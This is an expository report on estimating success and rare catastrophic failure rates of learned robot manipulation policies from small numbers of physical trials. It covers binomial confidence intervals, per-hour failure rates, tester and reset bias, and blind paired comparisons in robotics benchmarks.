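# Estimating rare failure rates of robot policies from limited physical trials

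## What is being measured, and why are there so few trials?

A robot policy is a program that turns a robot's camera images and sensor readings into movements. A learned policy does this with a neural network, usually trained on demonstrations. A person steers the arm through a task dozens or hundreds of times, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the movements. Nobody can tell how often the finished network will fail by inspecting it, so researchers run it on a real robot, commonly ten to a hundred times, and count the successes.

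A count of failures in a small number of trials can distinguish a policy that fails half the time from one that seldom fails. It is much less useful for estimating the rate of a failure that happens once in several thousand runs, and some failures that rare injure people or wreck equipment. Estimating how often they happen is partly a statistical problem and partly a practical one, because every physical run takes up a robot and, in most laboratories, a person.

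### A robot arm, a cup and a rack

Suppose a policy controls a robot arm with a two-finger gripper, and its task is to pick up a cup from a kitchen counter and put it on a drying rack. A tester places the cup somewhere on the counter, starts the policy and watches. The run ends when the cup is on the rack or after forty seconds. The tester records success or failure, then puts the cup back on the counter (the reset). One such run, from the prepared scene to the scored outcome, is a trial, which many papers call a rollout.

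The tester needs a success criterion, a rule that sorts every possible ending into success or failure. "The cup is on the rack" is incomplete because it doesn't settle whether a run counts if the gripper drops the cup, picks it up again and racks it just before time runs out. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated above the table and then tipped the cup over while setting it down. Of the three of them watching, two called it a failure and one a success. They recommend writing the criterion out in detail beforehand and having someone other than its writer do the scoring. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the criterion should also cover time limits, retries, aborted runs and human help, since 90% success with retries is a different quantity from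 90% at the first attempt. A fuller criterion for the cup would be that it is on the rack within forty seconds, with retries allowed and no help from the tester.

A success rate also depends on which scenes the tester sets up. The test distribution is the range of cups, positions and lighting that the trials are drawn from, together with how often each occurs. Suppose the policy succeeds 98% of the time when the cup's handle faces the arm and 60% of the time when it faces away. Its overall success rate is 79% if the tester turns the handle away in half the trials, and 94% if the tester does so in one trial out of ten. Each figure is correct for its own test distribution. The success rate in a real kitchen may differ from both, because the kitchen has its own mix of cups and clutter, called the deployment distribution. Effects this large do occur in real tests. When Kress-Gazit's team tested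 two shirt-folding policies from five fixed starting arrangements, both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth.

### The independent-trials model

Nearly all the statistics of robot evaluation start from one simple model, which Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* For each trial, the tester draws a starting scene independently from one fixed distribution and runs the policy in it. The outcome is like the toss of a biased coin, with probability p of a 1 (success) and otherwise a 0 (failure). The true success rate, p, is unknown, and the observed fraction of successes is an estimate of it. The tester only has to be able to draw scenes from the distribution, not describe it.

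Under these assumptions the number of successes K in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

If the cup policy has p = 0.9, it completes all of ten trials with probability 0.35, and it completes eight or fewer with probability 0.26. So two laboratories could test the same policy honestly and publish 100% and 80%. (How wide a range of p a given count leaves open is the subject of the next section.)

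The fixed p is an average over randomly drawn scenes, so some scenes can be harder than others. The model does require three conditions, however, and any of them can fail in a working laboratory.

- The policy stays the same. Nobody retrains the network, retunes the controller or swaps the gripper's fingertips between trial 12 and trial 13.
- The distribution stays the same. The sun does not move across the counter, and the tester does not drift towards placing the cup where the arm reaches it easily.
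- No trial influences another. A cup that comes out of one trial wet or chipped changes the next one.

Kress-Gazit and her co-authors appear to have encountered a breach of the second condition. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the starting arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, they ran it eight more times from the same four arrangements, and it failed every time. If p were still 0.65, the probability of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,400, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The policy was sensitive to something that had changed in the room. A later section covers how much such breaches distort results.

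### Ordinary failures and catastrophic ones

Most failed trials are harmless. The gripper closes beside the cup, the cup ends up lying on the counter, or time runs out, and the tester resets the scene. A catastrophic failure injures someone or does damage that resetting the scene cannot undo. For example, the arm might strike the tester's hand or bend its gripper by driving it into the counter. The same model covers these failures, with a second probability q that a trial contains one.

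A trial can meet the success criterion and still be catastrophic, so q is not simply a part of the failure rate 1 − p. For example, the arm may rack the cup and then sweep a glass onto the floor on its way back, which counts as a success unless the criterion forbids it. Testers therefore have to record harm separately. Kress-Gazit's group did something close to this for three pancake-flipping policies by including a line for collisions on the score sheet. The policy that succeeded in 11 of 17 trials collided with something in two of them, while a much worse policy, with 4 successes in 23, had no collisions. Success was a poor proxy for collisions in these trials, although the numbers are far too small to rank the policies by safety.

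*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects from one bin to another, classifies failures differently. It separates timeouts from "hard failures", which are objects lost outside the workspace or left on the table at the end, and safety stops. A battery dropped on the floor therefore counts as a hard failure, though it is hardly a catastrophe. The safety stops are more informative, because the tester may intervene during a run only to stop the robot for safety. The tester stopped ACT, a comparatively simple imitation policy, in 2.0% of its 151 runs, and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (a policy built on a network that has already learned from images and text), in 18.6% of its 118. It is unknown how many of the stopped runs would have ended in damage, so these percentages measure how often a person was worried enough to stop the robot, which is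 related to q but may be many times larger.

### Rates per trial and rates per hour

Robot papers report failures per trial, but a kitchen owner or a safety engineer would more naturally ask about failures per hour of operation. At r trials an hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures per hour is r · q, and the mean operating time between them is 1 / (r · q) hours. The cup robot does one trial a minute, with up to forty seconds of movement and the rest for the reset, so r = 60. The chance of at least one catastrophic failure in an eight-hour shift of 480 trials is 1 − (1 − q)^480.

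| Catastrophic failures per trial | Expected per hour | Mean time between them | Chance of at least one in an 8-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 1 h 40 min | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 16 h 40 min | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | 167 h | 4.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00006 | 16,667 h (1.9 years without a break) | 0.05% |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds respectable for a single trial, and it means an accident every two working days or so.

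One trial a minute is a realistic pace for a well-organised test. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with standardised resets, reports 180 physical trials over 18 tasks in 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds a trial, including the reset, the policy's computation and the movement. The pace in use may differ from the pace in the laboratory. A household robot that racks a cup every ten minutes has a tenth of the hourly failure rate of one that racks a cup every minute at the same q. Speeding up the arm raises the hourly rate even if q stays the same.

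The definition of failure also matters. Arkhangelskiy computes mean time between failures as the average time spent per operation (capped at the time limit) divided by the fraction of operations that did not finish within the limit. A longer limit raises the average time and lowers the fraction unfinished, so the mean time between failures goes up even though the robot's behavior does not change. The definition of a catastrophic failure should not depend on the time limit, but evaluators still have to decide whether to count hours of movement, hours switched on, or hours including resets and repairs. Gao and colleagues ask for explicit denominators for this reason.

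### How many trials papers run

In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) reviewed 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands and recorded the number of trials behind their reported success rates. Eighty-nine of the papers included an experiment on a real robot, and 19 of those did not give a number of trials. Of the other 70, 39 gave a count per condition, meaning the trials of one method on one task or in one setting. The median count was 15, and the most common was 10, used in 16 of the 39 papers. Another 24 papers gave only a total over all conditions, from 12 to 750, and Abuelsamen could not tell which kind of count the remaining seven gave. He keeps the two kinds separate because a total of 240 trials over many objects and a count of 20 per condition can describe experiments of about the same size.

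These figures have limitations. Abuelsamen, an independent researcher, wrote the survey alone and used a language model to help take notes on the papers. He warns that a detail missing from the notes may still be in the paper. When he rechecked 34 papers that seemed to give no trial count, 15 turned out to have one, which left 19, and that number may fall further. The survey also covers only multi-fingered hands, whereas many robot policies, including the one in the cup example, control a simple gripper.

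Outside that niche, Arkhangelskiy tabulated a smaller set of 13 papers from 2023 to 2025, mostly on vision-language-action models and their forerunners. These papers also usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company and was arguing for his own benchmark. His count is also not fully independent of Abuelsamen's, because a few papers appear in both. Still, Snyder and colleagues, and more recently *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), give 10 to 60 trials as the normal range in robot manipulation, and nothing in these sources points to a much larger typical number. If a policy's catastrophic failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 15 trials has a 1.5% chance of containing even one such failure.

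### What a trial costs

Snyder and colleagues attribute the small number of trials to the human effort of resetting the scene and the slowness of large policies, which need time to compute each movement. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, document 3,118 trials of seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks. Before each trial, an operator reset the scene and rearranged the objects by hand. The same operator watched over three robot stations, decided when to stop each run and labelled the result. Many benchmarks now prescribe the starting scene precisely, but according to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), a person still has to set it up before each trial.

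*R2S-Eval* (2026) reports that the total operator time for setting up, monitoring, resetting and recording grew roughly linearly with the number of tasks or trials, so the hundredth trial takes about as much operator time as the first.

Trials also take up the robot's time. In Arkhangelskiy's tests the best policies took about 77 seconds per object on average, against 10.5 seconds for a person steering the same arm by remote control. Hardware also wears, as did some of the objects in the Selvaraj trials, and a failed attempt may break an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a small experiment in which two policies on one cheap arm undid each other's work, so that nobody had to reset the scene routinely. A log recorded time, joint movement and human help for every attempt. People still had to step in, and one of the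 two scheduling rules under test needed more human time than the other, mostly because cubes had ended up out of the arm's reach. A catastrophic failure would do the most damage, so the tester has a good reason to press the stop button early. But stopping early removes the event that a safety estimate needs to count.

The time each trial takes does not fully explain a median of 15 trials. At one trial a minute, 15 trials take a quarter of an hour. Abuelsamen proposes a far stricter protocol, which needs 942 trials to compare two policies on three tasks, and estimates that they would take about 16 hours before repairs and scoring. The total would probably be higher. An earlier evaluation he cites, of one general-purpose policy, took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour, or about two and a half minutes per trial. Even at that rate, the 942 trials would be a week's work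 or less for one person, in projects that run for months.

Covering many policies and tasks uses up the trial budget. The benchmark behind the Selvaraj trials aimed for 30 trials per policy on each task, more than most papers manage. It had seven policies and 12 tasks, so it needed 2,520 trials. A laboratory with a fixed number of robot hours can test many tasks a few times each or a few tasks many times, and the first choice makes the more impressive paper. Abuelsamen thinks that for this to change, reviewers would have to start rewarding 57 carefully matched trials on one task over 20 unmatched trials on each of five, and he sees no sign of that. In his corpus, the share of papers that state a trial count has risen from about three fifths to two thirds since 2025, but the counts themselves have not changed.

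## What do ten or a hundred trials say about a success rate?

Suppose the cup policy racks ten cups out of ten. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would do that in about 11% of ten-cup tests, a policy with 70% in about 3%, and a policy with 50% in about 0.1%. So the perfect score makes a 50% success rate hard to believe, but a wide range of higher rates remains plausible.

A confidence interval turns this reasoning into a rule for computing a lower and an upper limit on the true success rate p from the number of successes. A 95% rule should produce a range that contains p in at least 95% of repeated tests. The 95% describes the rule over many tests, not the probability that p lies inside any one published range. A rule's coverage is the share of tests in which its range actually contains p, for a given p and number of trials n. Several rules are labeled "95%", but their coverage differs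 a great deal with ten or twenty trials and a high success rate.

### The textbook interval

The number of successes K has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the observed fraction p̂ = K/n has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n the distribution of p̂ is close to a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within z = 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation depends on the unknown p, and the textbook solution is to put p̂ in its place:

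p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This is the Wald interval. For 9 successes in 10 trials, it runs from 71% to 109%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 10 in 10, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which would mean that ten trials had proved the policy never fails. The error comes from substituting p̂ for the true success rate, because a sample without failures has no spread even though the policy that produced it may well fail.

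If the true rate is 90%, the Wald interval from ten trials contains it 65% of the time, because it misses whenever the policy succeeds in all ten trials or in five or fewer.

More trials do not reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage for many combinations of p and n and found that it fluctuates. For an event with a probability of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the upper limit when exactly one event occurs, about 2.96/n, falls below 0.5% at the 592nd trial. The interval then misses the true probability in every test with exactly one event, which is about 15% of tests. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. Brown and his colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5%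 or lower under this condition, however large n is.

### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve and drops the substitution. It contains every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 true standard deviations, meaning every p that satisfies (p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n. Solving this quadratic inequality for p gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

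For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which for ten trials is 10/13.84, or 72%. The interval always stays between 0 and 100%. Its coverage is approximately 95%, but this is not guaranteed for any particular p.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. After k successes, its lower limit is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would:

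P(K ≥ k) = 0.025 at p = lower limit
P(K ≤ k) = 0.025 at p = upper limit

For ten successes in ten trials, the first line becomes p¹⁰ = 0.025, so the lower limit is 69%, and the upper limit is 100% by convention. Software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). Under the independent-trials model, the coverage is at least 95% for every p and every n. It is usually higher because K can take only n + 1 values, so the probability of missing p on each side is usually below 2.5%.

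A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about p before the trials. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after k successes in n trials (the posterior) is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior thus works like a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures added to the count. A uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats all success rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, carries half that weight and leans slightly towards rates near 0 and 100%. Cutting 2.5% off each end of the posterior leaves the 95% interval:

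from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½)

By convention, the upper limit is 100% after a perfect score. Many readers want to say that the success rate p lies inside an interval with 95% probability. A 95% Bayesian interval lets them say this, but only if they accept the prior. Its coverage averages 95% over success rates drawn from the prior and can be lower at a particular rate.

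These are the two-sided 95% intervals for five results, in percent:

| Successes / trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 71.4–108.6 | 59.6–98.2 | 55.5–99.7 | 61.9–98.9 |
| 10/10 | 100–100 | 72.2–100 | 69.2–100 | 78.3–100 |
| 18/20 | 76.9–103.1 | 69.9–97.2 | 68.3–98.8 | 71.6–97.9 |
| 20/20 | 100–100 | 83.9–100 | 83.2–100 | 88.3–100 |
| 90/100 | 84.1–95.9 | 82.6–94.5 | 82.4–95.1 | 83.0–94.7 |

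The results in the first, third and fifth rows could all be reported as "90% success", but their Clopper-Pearson limits rule out success rates below 55%, 68% and 82% respectively. Ten successes in ten trials are about as informative as 18 in 20 about how bad the policy might be, since the lower limits are within a percentage point of each other. By 100 trials, the choice of formula hardly matters.

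### Which interval to trust

For ten trials of a policy with a true success rate of 90%, coverage is 65% for Wald, 93% for Wilson, and 98.7% for both Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson. Comparisons over the whole range of p give similar results. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports average coverage at 20 trials of 85.1% for Wald and 95.3% for Wilson. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For more than 40, they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, a simpler relative of Wilson's. At the 95% level, it amounts to adding two successes and two failures and then using the Wald formula. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the analyst insists on at least 95% coverage at every p.

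That advice suits someone who wants good accuracy on average over all success rates. Robot evaluators often care about rates close to 100%, where an interval's coverage can fall well below its average. Brown's group found that the Wilson interval's coverage dips to about 84% in a narrow range where the expected number of failures in the whole test is around 0.18, which for 20 trials means a success rate of roughly 99%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a worst coverage of 89% for Wilson, at 11 trials and a success rate of 95%. The two figures probably differ because of how finely each calculation sampled the success rate. The misses in the dip are on the safe side, because they occur when one unlucky failure makes a very good policy look worse than it is.

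After a perfect score, the Wilson and Jeffreys lower limits are too high. The Wilson limit for 10/10 is 72.2%, but a policy with that true success rate scores ten out of ten in 3.9% of tests, rather than the intended 2.5%. At the Jeffreys limit of 78.3%, the figure is nearly 9%. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that Wilson's coverage looks better when both tails are counted together, but a claim that a policy succeeds at least a given share of the time depends on only one tail. Brown's group proposed replacing the Jeffreys limit after a perfect score with (0.025)^(1/n), which is the Clopper-Pearson limit.

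Wilson is a sensible default for describing a middling success rate. For a claim that a policy meets a requirement, especially after a perfect score, the Clopper-Pearson guarantee seems worth the more conservative lower limit, which in the table is at most about four points below Wilson's. The 2026 comparison also treats the added conservatism as modest, though it prefers Agresti-Coull.

### Trials needed for plus or minus ten points

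The half-width of the Wald interval is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where the half-width becomes 0.98/√n. A half-width of 0.10 then requires n = (0.98/0.10)² ≈ 96 trials. The Wilson interval requires 93 trials in the same worst case, and the Clopper-Pearson interval requires slightly more than 100. Abuelsamen therefore sets the count for reporting a single success rate at 100 physical trials.

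Precision improves only with the square root of the number of trials. In the worst case, the Wilson interval is ±26 points at 10 trials, ±23 at 15 (the median in his survey), ±20 at 20, and ±13 at 50. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 380 trials. A policy with a success rate near 90% needs fewer, about 35 for ±10 points by the Wald formula, but the tester would have to know beforehand that the rate was that high.

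A margin of error of ten percentage points is also a poor target when failures are rare. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for judging the margin of error relative to the proportion itself, and a ten-point margin around a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is too wide to be useful. A later section covers bounds from failure-free trials. Comparing two policies requires a different calculation, which this report covers with the tests that can stop early.

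### A Bayesian example with pancakes

Kress-Gazit and colleagues applied the Bayesian method to two of their pancake-flipping policies. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). With a uniform prior for each, the posteriors are Beta(16, 4) and Beta(12, 7). If we repeatedly draw one success rate from each posterior, B's is higher in 11% of draws. So despite A's 18-point lead, there is about an 11% chance that B is the better policy.

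They also redrew the posteriors with different counts but roughly the same percentages. With 5 of 6 successes for A and 6 of 9 for B, the same calculation gives B a 28% chance of being better. With 150 of 180 for A and 110 of 170 for B, the chance is far below one in a thousand. They ask for counts as well as percentages because a reader who sees only "83% against 65%" cannot tell these cases apart.

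The uniform prior adds two imaginary trials per policy, one success and one failure, which is little compared with 17 or 18 real ones. Switching to the Jeffreys prior only changes the chance that B is better from 11% to about 10%. A stronger prior has a larger effect. Suppose the laboratory had tested similar policies before and expected any new one to succeed about 75% of the time, with as much confidence as 20 trials would give. This is a Beta(15, 5) prior, and it would raise the chance that B is better to 19%, because it pulls the estimates for both policies towards 75%. This improves the estimates if the earlier policies really were similar, since the old trials are then evidence about the new policies. Otherwise, it gives each policy the weight of 20 trials that never happened. An evaluator who uses such a prior should also publish the raw counts, so that others can redo the calculation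 with their own priors.

Success counts can also hide differences in how policies fail, even when those differences are visible in the same trials. In another of their tests, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, and the posteriors for the two success rates overlapped almost completely. When one policy failed, it mostly hadn't grasped the bar or had dropped it early, while the other picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place.

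### Bounds on a whole distribution of scores

A trial can yield a score, such as the fraction of the task completed, rather than just a success or a failure. A policy with a good average score may still occasionally do terribly, so Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) bound the whole distribution of scores in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*

Let F(x) be the probability that a trial scores x or less. After n trials, the observed share of scores at or below x, written Fₙ(x), estimates it. The upper bound is the observed curve shifted up by a constant:

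F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + ε, for every x at once, with 95% confidence

For 95% confidence, a formula from 1956, improved in 1990, gives an ε of √(ln 20/(2n)). Vincent's team uses a slightly smaller exact value from 1951. ε depends on n and the confidence level, not on the shape of the distribution, so the evaluator only has to assume that the trials are independent draws from one distribution. For 40 trials, ε is about 0.19. If four of the 40 trials (10%) scored 0.2 or less, then with 95% confidence at most 29% of all trials under those conditions would score that low. The bound holds at every x simultaneously, so the evaluator can choose the threshold after seeing the data.

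This freedom makes the bound loose at the low end of the scale, so the method describes the bulk of a distribution well but is poor at describing rare, severe failures. Even if none of the 40 trials scored below 0.2, the bound still allows up to 19% of future trials to do so, while a Clopper-Pearson bound for a threshold fixed in advance would allow about 7%.

For plain success or failure, the same paper revives a lower bound that is tighter than Clopper-Pearson. A computer adds a random number U between 0 and 1 to the number of successes, which smooths out the jumps that make Clopper-Pearson conservative. The resulting one-sided bound has exactly 95% coverage, and on average it falls short of the true rate by as little as any valid bound can. For ten successes in ten trials, Clopper-Pearson's one-sided limit is 74%, while the randomised limit is 79% if U is 0.5 and 100% if U exceeds 0.95.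 One perfect test in twenty therefore gives a lower bound of 100%, the same absurd result that the Wald interval gives. That would be hard to defend to the owner of the kitchen where the robot will work, even though the method's long-run error rate is correct.

They checked both bounds in simulation on five manipulation tasks with recoloured objects or surroundings. For each task, they used 1,000 trials to establish the true distribution, then computed 100 bounds from 40 trials each. The success-rate bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases and the whole-distribution bounds in 91% to 97%, about the spread around 95% expected by chance. The recolouring had unpredictable effects, badly hurting the policies on two tasks and hardly affecting the other three.

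In the hardware tests, Vincent's team applied the success-rate bound to a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The demonstrations had nothing else on the table, so the team added objects and ran 50 trials in each of two settings. With another red object in view, the policy succeeded 4 times, which gives a lower bound of 3.5% on its success rate. With added objects of other colours, it succeeded 38 times, which gives a lower bound of 64.1%. A user who requires a 60% success rate could accept the policy for the second setting at 95% confidence, but would have to reject or retrain it for the first.

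### The conditions the trials came from

The ice-pouring policy and the sink were the same in both settings. Someone who had run only the 38-out-of-50 test would have had a respectable number of trials and a correctly computed bound, but no sign that a red mug could reduce the success rate to 8%. Vincent and colleagues state that the bounds are valid only for the environment that the trials were drawn from. That environment can also change over time. For the shirt-folding policy that failed after the laboratory was reorganised, the Clopper-Pearson intervals before and after are 41% to 85% and 0% to 37%. The intervals do not overlap, though each may be valid for the room as it was on the day.

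Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals all have this limit, and running more trials does not remove it. A thousand trials of the cup policy, with the handle turned away in half of them, would give an interval of about 76% to 81%, but the policy would still succeed only 60% of the time for a left-handed owner who always leaves the handle facing away.

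## How much do the tester, the reset and the scoring change the result?

Most laboratories don't randomize the starting scenes. After each trial, the tester resets the scene by hand, for example by picking up a cup and putting it down somewhere else, so the distribution of test scenes depends on the tester's habits and perhaps on the result they hope for. The tester often also decides when to end a run and whether it succeeded. The confidence intervals in the previous section don't account for these effects, because they assume that the scenes come from one fixed distribution and that the recorded outcomes are correct.

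### Three kinds of tester

In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. RoboChallenge is a service that lets outside researchers test their policies on ten robots over the internet. Its operators had found that one model's success rate on one task, with the same props, could change from 0% to 100% between tests. Luck is a poor explanation for such a change. If each test had ten trials, as the service's benchmark tests do, a policy with a constant success rate would succeed in none and then in all ten at most about once in a million pairs of tests.

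The experienced testers had collected the training demonstrations, and Yakefu's team told them to place the objects the same way. The uninstructed testers were seeing the task for the first time and had only its written description. The result-seeking testers had built the policies and tried to raise the success rate as far as they could, and they got better results than the others. The uninstructed testers' results were less stable. The experienced testers came closer to a fair test, although people find it hard to reproduce a distribution of placements by hand.

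The result-seeking testers could influence the results without misreporting anything. They watched which placements worked and moved the objects accordingly, in a way that looked random. Yakefu's team plotted the positions one tester had chosen for a box and found a favourable region of locations and orientations that the tester had learned to use. The team calls this the sweet-spot effect. An uninstructed tester may accidentally place objects in such a region, or in one where the policy usually fails.

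The experiment covered only two tasks, and the groups differed in knowledge as well as motive, so it is better evidence that the tester matters than of how much. For a sense of the possible size, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, describe a policy that succeeded 86% of the time overall, with 95% of its failures in a quarter of the starting states. By arithmetic, it failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and about 0.9% of the time everywhere else. A tester who avoided the difficult quarter would report 99% success, and one who used nothing else would report 47%. (If the team picked out the quarter by looking at where the failures fell, some of the concentration is luck, and the real contrast is smaller.)

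Kress-Gazit and colleagues had already advised laboratories not to let the people who record demonstrations run the tests, because those people know how to set up a scene for maximum success. RoboChallenge's experienced testers were such people, and they did comparatively well, presumably because they were told to imitate the demonstrations and not to get a high score. It is safer not to let the tester choose the placement.

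### Resetting to a photograph

RoboChallenge uses an image overlay to guide the reset. The team keeps some of the demonstrations out of the training data to use as references. Before each trial, the tester's screen shows the first frame of a reference demonstration on top of the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. The tester no longer has to know how the demonstrations were made. Yakefu and colleagues found the results more stable than those of the experienced testers, but they report this as an observation, not a measured effect. They don't control day-to-day changes in lighting or slow camera drift because they think a good policy should cope with them.

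A fixed set of photographs makes a test repeatable, but the scenes they show may be unrepresentative. RoboChallenge runs ten trials per task. Suppose a laboratory draws ten reference scenes at random for the policy in *Mulligan* and reuses them in every test. There is a 5.6% chance that none of the ten comes from the difficult quarter, in which case the policy's expected score is about 99%. There is a 7.8% chance that five or more do, in which case its expected score is 73% or less. The true rate is 86% in both cases. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because every repetition uses the same scenes.

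Developers can also tune a policy to scenes they know. Yakefu's team acknowledges this possibility but says it has not observed it. The risk is greater when test runs become training data. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran a humanoid robot's policy 100 times per task on a fixed evaluation suite, trained the next version on those runs, and tested it on the same suite. After two rounds the success rate was close to 100%, but some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test. Ankile and colleagues avoided this by drawing 50 new starting states for each round of testing and using the same 50 for every method under comparison. Their operator placed the objects from a diagram.

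### Stable scores and fair rankings

Yakefu and colleagues distinguish a test's stability from its fairness. A test is stable if a policy gets about the same score each time the test is repeated, and fair if policies rank in the same order every time. A perfectly stable test would also be fair, but a fair test can be unstable if, for example, all the policies do better on Monday than on Tuesday.

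*JustRUA* (2026), a study of language-model agents that control robots, tested an agent at low and medium reasoning effort in eight rounds, each with its own arrangement of objects. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across rounds, but there are only eight points, and nobody has yet separated the difficulty of the arrangements from ordinary run-to-run variation. At medium effort, the agent scored 42.4 in the first round and averaged 35.9 over all eight, so the first round alone would have overstated its score by more than six points. Medium effort scored higher than low effort both in the first round and on average.

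The ranking becomes unreliable when the policies or robots face different scenes. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) compared two robots, Spot and Stretch, on small random subsets of a larger set of scenes. On a drawer-opening task, the choice of subset could reverse which robot appeared better. If one laboratory's ten scenes include one from the difficult quarter and another's include four, the policy in *Mulligan* has an expected score of 94% in the first laboratory and 78% in the second.

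### A blind comparison, step by step

A laboratory that only needs to know which of several policies is best can give them all the same scenes and hide their identities from the tester. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, did this at Toyota Research Institute, in about 1,800 physical trials. They wanted to know whether training on many tasks first makes a policy better at a particular one. For three policies that rack cups, their procedure would go like this:

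1. Before the first trial, the laboratory writes down the success criterion and a list of yes/no questions about intermediate steps, such as whether the robot grasped the cup.
2. The tester arranges the counter to match an image overlay.
3. A computer puts the three policies in random order and starts the first one without identifying it.
4. The tester watches, answers the questions and records success or failure.
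5. The tester restores the same scene and runs the next policy, until each has had one trial. These three trials form a bundle.
6. The tester moves on to a new scene, and the computer draws a new order.

The Toyota team used 50 such scenes per task and condition. If the sun moves across the counter or the gripper wears during the day, the change affects all three policies about equally. The random order prevents any one policy from always running first, when the tester is fresh and the cup is dry. Because the tester does not know which policy will run next, they cannot place the cup to favor the one they hope will win.

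Blinding protects the scoring less well than the reset. Policies often have recognisable styles, and a tester may guess after a few seconds that the hesitant one is the old baseline. By then the scene is already fixed, but the guess can still affect whether the tester counts a doubtful ending as a success. Criteria written beforehand and a second scorer who works from video both help.

Using the same scenes also makes the comparison more precise. If two policies have equal success rates p, and their outcomes in the same scene have correlation c, then the difference between their observed rates after n bundles has the variance

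2p(1 − p)(1 − c) / n

With separate random scenes, c is zero. If both policies had the failure pattern from *Mulligan*, with the same difficult quarter and otherwise independent outcomes, c would be 0.43. Fifty bundles would then be as informative about the difference as 87 trials per policy on separate scenes. (A later section covers the statistical tests for paired results.)

Several members of the Toyota team have since used the same procedure in *The Gaussian Is Enough* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which reports 1,250 physical trials of variants of one training method. The variants had helped when researchers trained policies from scratch, and the team expected larger gains in policies that already had broad training. They mostly found no detectable difference or a worse result. This finding is easier to believe because the testers were blinded and could not favour the variants they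 hoped would work. Ankile and colleagues at Stanford University also ran their 2,550 held-out physical test trials blind.

All of this supports claims about which policy is better under the tested conditions. Barreiros and colleagues say their absolute success rates matter less than the relative ones, because they could raise or lower the absolute rates by changing the tasks' difficulty, and they deliberately aimed for around 50%. For a catastrophic failure rate, however, the absolute number is the one that matters, because a kitchen owner can't decide whether to buy either policy knowing only that policy A injures people half as often as policy B.

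### A new scene for every pair

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) also uses blind comparison but does not standardize the scenes. Evaluators at seven universities use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only their network addresses, not their names. The evaluator then invents a task, arranges any scene, and runs the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. Afterwards, they give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which one was better and explain why. The task and the room can both change for the next pair of policies.

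Some tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the policies, so a simple count of wins would mislead. The ranking model therefore sorts comparisons into T types of task, which it infers from the results. For each type t it estimates the chance that each policy solves the task, and it adds up the chances that A succeeds where B fails:

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · sₜ(A) · (1 − sₜ(B))

νₜ is the share of comparisons of type t, and sₜ(A) depends on A's general ability, the difficulty of the type, and any special strength or weakness A has with that type. If both policies solve a type of task 99% of the time, A succeeds alone in only about 1% of those comparisons. Almost all the information comes from tasks that one of the policies fails.

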